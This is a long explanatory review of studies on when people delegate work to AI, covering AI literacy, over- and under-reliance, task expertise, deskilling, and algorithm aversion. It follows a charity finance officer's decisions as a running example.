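These are small differences. Even in the representative US sample, literacy accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in people's preferences.

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. People with lower literacy scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. But in the US sample, this sense of magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between literacy and preference.

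In the study of general openness, people with lower literacy scores rated AI as less capable than higher scorers did and feared it more, but were still slightly more open to using it. Their greater willingness is therefore not a sign of over-trust. Their lower ratings of AI's abilities also fit the earlier experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people with higher literacy scores expected the AI to be more accurate.

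The link depends on the task. Across the 26 tasks, it was weaker for those that people considered objective. In the last study, one group rated tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other rated related tasks that seem to need them less, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. The link reversed for the second set of tasks, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. If the charity's staff are similar, an officer who knows less about AI will be more willing than a more knowledgeable colleague to have the assistant write to the bereaved donor, but less willing to have it add up the ledger.

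Careless answering might produce part of this pattern. People who click at random will do badly on the literacy test and tend to score near the middle of the preference scale. If careful respondents mostly prefer a human, those middling scores make the careless ones look keener on AI. In the undergraduate study, 42% of participants failed an attention check. But the link remained when Tully and colleagues excluded them, and the later studies screened for attention, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured literacy but didn't teach it, so they can't say whether an officer who took a course would become less willing to use AI.

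### Choosing what to hand over

In an early experiment with 111 participants, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) tested whether teaching people about AI improves delegation. Those who had been taught delegated more in line with their own judgment of whether a task suited a human or an AI, and delegating this way was associated with better performance. They also became less inclined to use AI in future. The teaching seems to have helped people act on their beliefs about the AI, which helps only if those beliefs are roughly right. Biswas and colleagues, who measured literacy without teaching it, found no sign that it affected delegation except through people's beliefs about the AI.

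A more recent trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025), taught people which tasks not to give the AI. It randomly assigned 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education to watch a short animation, look at images with the same messages, or see neither. The animation and images explained that some health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT than others. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask it various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

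| | Riskier questions | Safer questions | Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 2.42 | 3.94 | 2.58 |
| Images | 2.69 | 3.90 | 2.84 |
| Neither | 3.12 | 3.89 | 3.17 |

The safer questions included what a blood test measures, and the riskier ones included what a result means and whether certain symptoms call for a doctor. People who had seen the material trusted ChatGPT less in general, but were just as willing to ask it the safer questions. People can therefore trust ChatGPT less in general without avoiding it for every question.

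The trial measured people's intentions just after telling them which questions were risky, so some may simply have repeated the lesson. The lesson can also go out of date. Ayre and colleagues based it on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and they note that ChatGPT has since overcome some of its limitations by drawing on real sources. If a newer assistant interprets blood tests well, the same animation would teach people to rely on it too little.

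### Judging one's own results

People who use AI for a task also have to judge whether the result is good enough to send. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used GPT-4o to answer 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. On average they got 13 right and thought they had got 16.5. A large sample in earlier research had averaged 9.5 without AI, so the AI did help. But GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, so on average people did not improve on its answers. More than half said they copied in the questions and accepted the AI's answers with little scrutiny.

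Participants also rated their own AI literacy on the SNAIL scale, which covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their results more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 among the 245 people who used AI in a second study. They did no better on the problems than other participants, and in the second study their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. The other two parts of the scale correlated more weakly with overestimation, and only one of those four correlations across the two studies was statistically significant.

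This is weak evidence that AI literacy makes people overconfident. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation, and participants rated their own literacy. People who think highly of their technical knowledge may also think highly of their answers, however much they know. Participants also rated their literacy after doing the problems, so feeling that they had done well could have raised their ratings of both their literacy and their performance.

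The second study also included 207 people who worked without AI. They overestimated their results by 3.9 problems, compared with 3.8 for those with AI, so overconfidence wasn't limited to people using AI. The researchers didn't collect literacy ratings from this group, so the study can't show whether people who consider themselves technical also overrate the work they do alone.

The studies suggest that technical understanding does little to prevent overconfidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI (*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release from the Finnish research institute HIIT).

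### Questioning what the AI produces

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) studied behavior directly from conversation logs. It used AI classifiers to look for 11 behaviors in 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on Claude's answers instead of accepting the first one and moving on. These users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as the others and pointed out missing context four times as often.

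Some of this difference is almost automatic, because a user who asks Claude to justify its answer is building on the previous exchange, and a longer conversation gives more chances to ask questions. Telling people to iterate might therefore make them send more messages without making them more critical.

Other figures in the index show that users can iterate more while questioning less. About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

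| Behavior | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

People described what they wanted more carefully but were less critical of the result. Anthropic suggests that people may not question a polished output because it looks finished. Factual accuracy may also matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of an app. Users may also check artifacts outside the conversation. If the officer has Claude produce her report and then compares it with the ledger in a spreadsheet, the index records her as not checking.

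Anthropic calls these behaviors fluency, but the index doesn't measure what users know, so it can't show whether people with more AI literacy check AI outputs more. Researchers have to test that by teaching AI literacy to some people and not others.

### Trials of literacy training

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran such a trial with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Half of them, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with examples of its mistakes. The others read only a short general introduction to ChatGPT. All the pupils then worked on eight math puzzles. Each puzzle came with an answer from GPT-4o, which they could accept or reject, and four of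 the answers were wrong.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Literacy text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

Pupils who read the literacy text rejected more of ChatGPT's answers, mostly correct ones. Under-reliance rose from 19.1% to 36.8%, while the fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without helping them tell good answers from bad. They still felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, which is another case where self-ratings did not match behavior.

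With only 36 pupils, these estimates are very imprecise. The data are consistent with the text reducing over-reliance by up to 27 points or increasing it by up to 13. The evidence for an increase in under-reliance is stronger, but that increase could be as small as 2 points.

Earlier trials with simpler AI systems had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which warning people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. But in image classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau, a general call for skepticism tended to make people perform worse, according to their research center, TRR 318.

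Practice may work better than reading. Clerc and colleagues gave some of their pupils a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, in which they practiced predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and then revising the prompt. Two days later, these pupils and a control group did the science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

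| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The small difference between the groups in accepting good prompts may be due to chance, so there is little sign of the general suspicion seen in the Estonian trial. The workshop pupils were not clearly better than the control group at telling good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed, much as the teaching in the 2023 delegation experiment helped people act on their own judgments.

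This trial assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed to begin with, for example in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The trial also doesn't show whether the new habits last longer than two days.

Literacy training can therefore reduce something close to over-reliance, but it can also increase under-reliance. The trials differ in length, subject and pupils' age, so they don't show which difference matters most, though the content of the teaching plausibly does.

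### How models work, and where a given model fails

The Estonian text was mostly about ChatGPT in general, and its readers rejected good answers along with bad ones. The Australian animation identified particular kinds of question, and its viewers became wary of only those. Chiang and Yin's successful warning was also about a specific weakness. People who rated their technical understanding higher were slightly more overconfident. This evidence favors teaching people where a given model fails over teaching them how models work, but it is indirect because none of these trials taught the two kinds of knowledge to different groups doing the same task. The French workshop taught both, so its success doesn't favor either.

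The cost model gives a reason to expect this result, because it needs a separate estimate of accuracy for each task. If the officer learns only that language models predict text and sometimes make things up, she has reason to doubt the totals as much as the explanations. But if she learns that this assistant calculates totals by running code and guesses at causes, she will doubt only the explanations. This second lesson is also about how the assistant works, so technical knowledge can help when it shows which tasks an assistant does well and which it does badly.

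She is unlikely to find such facts in benchmark scores. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that 85% accuracy on a standard test may mean nothing to an everyday user. It proposes that literacy efforts include simple reports on how a model is likely to behave.

Specific knowledge about an AI assistant goes out of date sooner than general knowledge. A report on last year's assistant may describe failures that the new one no longer has and omit new ones. It remains useful to know that reliability varies by task and changes with each version. An officer who knows this can repeat the test on last year's twelve claims whenever a new version comes out.

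European law requires organizations to support AI literacy but lets them decide the content. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally required organizations that provide or use AI systems to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, "to their best extent" (European Commission, *Article 4*). In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final amendment kept a weaker duty. It is Regulation 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. These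 measures must reflect what people know and how they will use the AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The *AI literacy* page of the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty covers chatbots and organizations of any size, and requires no certificate or standard course. A small charity in the EU could perhaps comply by giving its officer a text like the one in the Estonian trial. But the German regulator also tells organizations to consider the risks of the specific system in the context where they use it, which is closer to the kind of teaching that the trials support.

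## Task expertise: who can judge the result

Suppose the finance officer has learned that her assistant often puts grants in the wrong year. This helps her only if she knows which year each grant belongs in.

In the cost model, task expertise raises d, the share of errors the officer catches. It can also raise p, the chance that the assistant's work is right, because she can tell the assistant what a correct claim needs. When p is 0.80, a claim she delegates and checks takes 26.5 minutes on average. With the same assistant, a volunteer who catches only one error in four would average 55.5 minutes. If the officer's better instructions raise p to 0.90, her average falls to about 18 minutes.

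### Knowing what to ask for

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,749 prompts in which 80 students who had each taken one programming course asked a language model to write small programs. In one exercise, the program had to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained the multiplication and the tax correctly, but the program failed because it didn't round the answer to two decimal places. It worked once the student added a sentence about rounding.

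Across the exercises, prompts that left out a necessary fact almost always failed. Replacing the students' words with correct technical terms rarely helped, and students who got stuck had often reworded a prompt without adding any information. The model in these exercises is now very old. A current one would probably round a bill without being told to, but it can't infer that a particular funder counts volunteers' bus fares as staff costs.

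Knowing which facts a model needs is partly AI literacy, so these prompts don't cleanly separate the two kinds of knowledge. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025) compared them more directly in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*. They followed 36 students on a graduate course through four data-analysis assignments, on which the students could use Google's Gemini assistant. Students with more technical experience got better grades, while experience with language models and communication skills made no detectable difference. The link with technical experience was barely statistically significant. The study also relied on students' ratings of their own experience, which are a poor measure of AI literacy, so it may understate how much AI literacy matters.

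The advantage of expertise may also depend on how much time people have. In a separate exercise with about 15 minutes per task, the technically experienced students outperformed the novices when nobody had AI, but had no detectable advantage when everyone did. Perhaps AI quickly gets a novice to a passable answer, and only someone who knows the subject can use extra time to improve it.

### An error that looks like success

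*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* shows what can happen when people can't judge the result. In the study, 20 employees of a large technology company spent 30 minutes on the same assignment, using the agent GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All 20 had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text.

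As the instructions stated, the data had no column recording who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for it. Data scientists call such a column the label, the answer that a model learns to predict. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it made up a label from some of the other columns and then used those same columns to predict it. This error is called label leakage because the answer leaks into the information the model uses.

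Suppose the agent marks everyone with fewer than five hours of meetings a week as having left, then trains a model on meeting hours:

| Employee | Meeting hours | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 3 | Left | Left | Left |
| C | 9 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| D | 12 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model matches the invented label every time, so the notebook reports 100% accuracy. But the model has only learned the agent's five-hour rule, and it is right about two of the four real employees, no better than chance. The last column isn't in the data, so nothing in the notebook shows the problem. To notice it, a user has to ask where the label came from or wonder why resignations are so easy to predict.

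Label leakage occurred in 11 of the 20 notebooks, or 11 of the 15 that contained a trained model, and none of the 11 participants who made the error noticed it. The researchers classed eight participants as experts based on self-rated data-science experience and skills. Among people who had trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices made the error, a negligible difference in so small a group. Only two participants recognized or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

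Asking the agent to check itself didn't help either. One novice had agents criticize each other's work, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks with label leakage.

### Finished work and valid work

Participants who left more to the agent finished more of the assignment. The researchers scored each notebook for completeness and for validity, which included how it handled the missing label and whether it avoided leakage.

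| Who directed the implementation | Participants | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the agent | 13 | 68% | 52% |
| Mostly the participant | 6 | 27% | 62% |

The remaining participant refused to build anything. The difference in completeness is large, while the difference in validity is small and in the opposite direction. The validity comparison also covers only 17 notebooks, because three contained too little to judge. The time limit penalized careful people too, since the company had originally given job applicants several days for this assignment.

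People who stayed more involved also understood their work better. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22% when asked afterwards about the label, the columns their model used and any leakage. But three experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three subagents, which ran for so long that he had no time to review the result. A designer who pasted in the instructions and sent only one more prompt finished the assignment, but couldn't explain how the model worked.

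Participants who began with more trust in AI ended up more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Participants with more expertise also tended to be more trusting, and only one expert was distrustful, so the study provides little evidence about what trust does apart from expertise.

People's own ratings of how they delegate barely predicted what they did. Before the session, they rated how far they usually stay in charge when working with an agent, and the researchers later rated their behavior on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Experts were as likely to overstate their involvement as to understate it, or slightly more likely to understate it. The unfamiliar assignment may explain part of this gap, because people's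 own ratings were about their normal work.

Participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most caught errors stated openly in the text; 70%, for example, objected that the analysis left out employees who didn't use the product. But the notebook also reported correlations of about −0.005, practically zero, and then explained what a negative relationship would mean. Nobody noticed this error, although five of the 20 participants were data scientists. To catch it, they had to compare the explanation with the number above it, as the officer must compare the heating paragraph with the ledger.

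With 20 people from one company, one assignment and one agent, these results suggest hypotheses rather than establish general effects, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people in much less detail. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

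Claude typically took about 12 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in response to an expert's prompt, and about five in response to a novice's. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the Claude model, each step up its five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that adds up to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more before the adjustment.

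Experts also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

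Being a programmer mattered less than expertise in the task. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic rated expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

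### What a model can infer from a transcript

Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise from the transcript instead of testing her knowledge. Claude based the rating on how precisely she gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she corrected Claude or Claude corrected her. A model also judged from the transcript whether the user had achieved her goal. A success counted as verified only if there was also at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation.

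The ratings of expertise and success come from the same conversation, so they may influence each other. A user who is struggling may look like a novice partly because she has less chance to sound precise. Experts may also be more likely to run tests and save their changes, which would raise their verified success even if their work were no better. Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, but that doesn't remove either problem.

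Verified success also doesn't show that the result is correct. A notebook with label leakage runs without errors and reports excellent accuracy, and its author may well thank the agent for it, so the session could count as a verified success. Many sessions without verified success may have gone well but left no firm evidence. Even among novices, 77% of sessions reached at least partial success. Anthropic couldn't see whether people later used the work or threw it away, and the sessions are too long and complex for people to reliably check the model's ratings against their own.

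### Keeping the decisions and delegating the execution

Experts at the technology company tended to keep more of the work, while expert users of Claude Code got more work out of the agent with each prompt. The two studies' findings may be compatible, because a person can keep the important decisions and still delegate most of the execution.

If the officer writes, "Put each grant in the year named in its award letter, and list any grant without a letter," she has made two accounting decisions, which the assistant may need dozens of actions to carry out. A volunteer who writes "Do the claim" leaves both decisions to the assistant. The officer may therefore delegate more actions per prompt than the volunteer, even though she delegates fewer decisions.

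Other research on programmers fits this explanation. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. The developers planned and supervised the agents' work, gave the agents straightforward or repetitive tasks, and kept complex tasks and the core business logic for themselves. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers said that a good plan let agents work for long periods without supervision, in one case "for days without interruption". Writing the plan also helped them understand the feature before any code existed.

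Familiarity with the work probably matters too. One expert data scientist at the technology company usually read only the agent's summaries in his daily work, but did more by hand at the start when the data were new to him. Claude Code users may often be working on projects they already know.

However, a long run of actions doesn't prove that the user is in control. Claude took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself. An agent can take many actions because an expert gave it detailed instructions or because a novice left the decisions to it.

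### Losing the knowledge needed to check

Suppose the officer hands over every claim, and after a few years without practice her detection rate has fallen from 0.75 to 0.50. At p = 0.80, checked delegation now takes 41 minutes per claim instead of 26.5. Doing the claim herself still takes at least 60 minutes, and probably more because she is out of practice. In the model, delegation therefore remains her best choice for each claim even as the results get worse.

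In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants could use GPT-5 while practicing fraction or reading problems, and the others practiced without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

| | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
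|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the difference. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI. Weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second trial tested everyone before the AI was available, so its 6-point gap is more reliable. The difference in skipped problems in that trial may be due to chance.

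How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Those who had access but didn't use it solved 89%, perhaps because they were keener. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints kept people from doing worse.

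These trials lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Payment didn't depend on right answers, and people could skip problems without penalty. Those who had worked alone had just practiced 5 to 12 problems without help. The trials therefore show that using AI during practice can leave people less able or less willing to work alone straight afterwards, but not that an experienced bookkeeper loses skill or that the effect lasts until the next day.

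A trial with programmers measured something closer to the skill of checking. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging, which requires people to recognize that code is wrong and work out why. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. Those who used AI to ask about concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. As in the second fractions trial, participants chose how to use AI themselves.

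*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once that help was removed, but how much they had reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they had asked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that neither the trials by Liu and colleagues nor the trial with programmers establishes a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a study that found no later decline after AI assistance.

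Evidence on established experts comes mainly from medicine, and it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline among 13 Norwegian doctors. The six experienced ones found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that may be due to chance. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or working conditions could have hidden a loss of skill or created the appearance of one.

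Better tools could also weaken the incentive to stay in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. In its numerical example, an organization with a better checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. But the organization with the better checker stops paying for routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organization. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a sensible decision about everyday work can leave staff poorly prepared to take over.

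Some professions require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan note that US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Some programmers practice even though no rule requires it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

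The officer could do every sixth claim herself. If that practice kept her detection rate at 0.75, six claims would take her about 193 minutes on average, compared with 246 if she delegated them all and her rate fell to 0.50. Nobody has measured how much practice she would need to maintain her detection rate.

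## Does the option to edit make people hand over more?

An officer who stays in practice can correct the assistant's claims. Knowing that she is allowed to correct them may also make her more willing to hand them over, even if she seldom changes anything. This idea comes from experiments with statistical forecasts, published in 2018, in which Dietvorst and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the algorithm aversion they had reported in 2015.

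### Forecasts that people could change

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentiles of 20 real high school students on a standardized math test. They saw nine details about each student, such as favorite subject. A statistical model made predictions from the same details, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

The researchers measured accuracy by average absolute error, the average gap between a student's forecast and actual percentile, whether the forecast was too high or too low. Someone who forecast 60 and 40 for students who were at 75 and 35 would have an average error of 10. An average error of up to 5 percentiles earned a $5 bonus. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, so anyone off by more than 25 got nothing.

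Before making any forecasts, participants in three of the four groups had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using their own for all 20 students. In one group, those who chose the model's forecasts could not change them. In another, they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and in the third, they could change ten of the 20 by any amount. The fourth group saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked, without having to make this choice first.

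The table shows how many people chose the model in this experiment and two larger online ones. The airline experiment was one of four studies in an earlier version of the paper. The published version has three studies and moves this one to a supplement.

| Task | Participants | Chose the fixed model | Chose the model they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores | 288 | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles) |
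| | | | 73% (ten forecasts by any amount) |
| Students' test scores | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| | | | 71% (by up to 5) |
| | | | 68% (by up to 2) |
| US states' rank by airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks) |
| | | | 77% (ten forecasts by any amount) |

The option to edit also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In another experiment, letting people change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%.

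### Why two points worked as well as ten

The model's forecasts in that experiment were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced the average error only to 15.5, and both errors earned the same 20-cent bonus. Yet the share of participants who chose the model was 21 percentage points higher when they could make such changes.

Participants also adjusted the forecasts by much less than they were allowed to. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, by 2.6 when it was 5 and by 1.3 when it was 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but not necessarily more of it. They didn't test limits below 2 or above 10, so a limit of 1 percentile might have been too small to matter.

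The design may also have made the fixed model look worse. Participants in that group had to type out a sentence saying that they could not change the model's estimates, which drew attention to the restriction. If they chose the model, they still had to enter their own forecasts, even though these did not count. Some people may have rejected the fixed model because they wanted their work to matter.

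More people choosing the model doesn't necessarily give it more influence on the results. With a 10-point limit, more people chose the model than in the fixed group, but they also changed its forecasts, and final forecasts were not significantly closer to the model's than in the fixed group. They were significantly closer when the limit was 5 or 2 points.

### Satisfaction, and trust after errors

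The third published experiment looked at what happens after people have used the model. Its 818 online participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, change them by up to 10 percentiles or change them freely. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round.

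People who could edit the forecasts were more satisfied with their method than people who could not, and the 10-point limit did not reduce their satisfaction. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to edit chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

Editing may not be the only reason for this difference. People with the fixed model only looked at its forecasts in the first round, so they learned that it made mistakes but not how hard it was to do better. According to the earlier version by Dietvorst and colleagues, these people believed at the end that their own forecasts were more accurate than the model's, while people who had edited thought the two were about equally accurate. Both groups overrated human forecasts, though those who had edited did so less. In the second round, people who forecast alone were off by 24.5 percentiles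 on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged.

The earlier version also reports that people with the fixed model became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it after learning about its errors, while people who could edit did not. The published version leaves this comparison out of its main results. Participants read about two other methods before giving their second ratings, which could have changed their answers. So the evidence that editing protects trust after errors is weaker than the evidence that it attracts people to the model.

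### What the edits cost

In both experiments where people chose between a model's forecasts of test scores and their own, the groups that could edit the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not, because more of them used the model. In the airline experiment, however, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model much more often than the group that could not edit, but their errors were about the same size. They moved those ten forecasts by 4.2 ranks on average, while people with a 5-rank limit moved theirs by 1.8. Those who turned the model down also forecast unusually badly, perhaps because they were careless.

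Limits on editing also helped in the second round of the satisfaction experiment:

| Method | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

A rough calculation combines these errors with the choices in the online test-score experiment, where 47% chose the fixed model and 70% chose one they could edit. With the fixed model, the average error across everyone would be 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or 21.5 percentiles. With edits of up to 10 percentiles, it would be 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5, or 19.9. With free editing, it would be 21.5 again, because worse edits would cancel the benefit of more people using the model. People chose their own methods, so the errors in the table may partly reflect who chose each one. But the groups offered limited editing were still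 more accurate than those offered free editing when the researchers included everyone, regardless of which method they chose.

Letting people edit a model's recommendations helps less if they would use the model anyway. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland the same test-score task. Participants chose between recommendations from a model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change the recommendations and 73% of the time when they could. With the option to edit, they also felt more confident in the results, but their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

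The participants were no more likely to change the worst recommendations than the others. They changed 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. They had only the details that the model used, so they had little basis for knowing when it was wrong.

Someone with information the assistant lacks can improve its output by editing it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved forecasts but their small ones did not. A strict limit on the size of edits would block the useful changes. If the finance officer knows that the assistant has put a £10,000 grant in the wrong year, she can't correct the error when she is only allowed to change each figure by 2%.

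### Control over the result and control over the process

People can also have a say in how a model works. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, call this process control and contrast it with outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify the model's predictions. They repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control and added a new one on process control, recruiting participants on the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

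Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to rely on the model, but changing the model's inputs did not. Having both process and outcome control worked no better than having one. The later version, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), reports that the original finding on outcome control was hard to reproduce and held up only in part. The effect may therefore depend on who takes part and how the researchers set up the choice.

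A newer replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), was more successful. In it, 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model they could use was off by about 80 bikes on average. The share who chose it was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could change each one by up to 50 bikes.

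The groups that could edit the model's predictions were also more accurate. Average errors were 128 bikes with the fixed model, 110 with limited editing and 100 when people saw every prediction and could change it freely. Unlike in the test-score experiment, free editing did no worse than limited editing, but the limited-editing group here included people who had turned the model down and never saw its predictions.

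Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather, time of day and other details. The charts made no significant difference to how often people chose the model (63.9% with the charts, 60.2% without). The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but control seems to matter more to people than a single look at how the model works.

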